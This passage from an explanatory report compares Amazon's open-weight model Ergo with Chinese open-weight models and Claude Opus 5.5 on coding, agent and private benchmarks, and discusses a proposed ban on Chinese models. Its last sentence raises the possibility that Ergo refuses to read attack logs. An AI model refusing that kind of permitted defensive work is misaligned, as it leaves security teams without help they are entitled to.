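Amazon followed on 1 December with a much stronger model, Ergo. The table shows some of the results, in per cent, that Amazon (2026) published with it.

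| Model | Access | DeepSWE (programming) | AutomationBench-AA (agent tasks) | Amazon's private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | Open-weight, American | 74.2 | 70.0 | 65.4 |
| Beam | Open-weight, American | 42.0 | 48.5 | 26.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight, Chinese | 77.9 | 73.3 | 58.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight, Chinese | 69.5 | 62.2 | 44.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Hosted, American | 71.3 | 69.5 | 85.3 |

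Ergo is close to the best Chinese model and ahead of GLM-5.3 on all three tests. Its lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro on the private tasks needs some caution, because Amazon drew the tasks from its own businesses and may have designed Ergo for similar work. Claude Opus 5.5 beat Ergo by 20 points on those tasks. In a separate test of scientific work, Ergo scored 21.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 35.7%.

Eleven days before Ergo's release, the House committees complained that no American open-weight model could compete with the Chinese ones. Ergo makes this complaint much weaker, at least for programming. Companies worried about Chinese models can now run a serious American alternative privately, and a ban would hurt American users less than it would have in July.

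Ergo is harder to run than GLM-5.2. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). At 8 bits each, they would take up about 1,100 GB, almost filling the memory of a standard server with eight H200 chips. Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips, so it may be awkward to run elsewhere at first. A defender would also have to check that it does not refuse to read attack logs.
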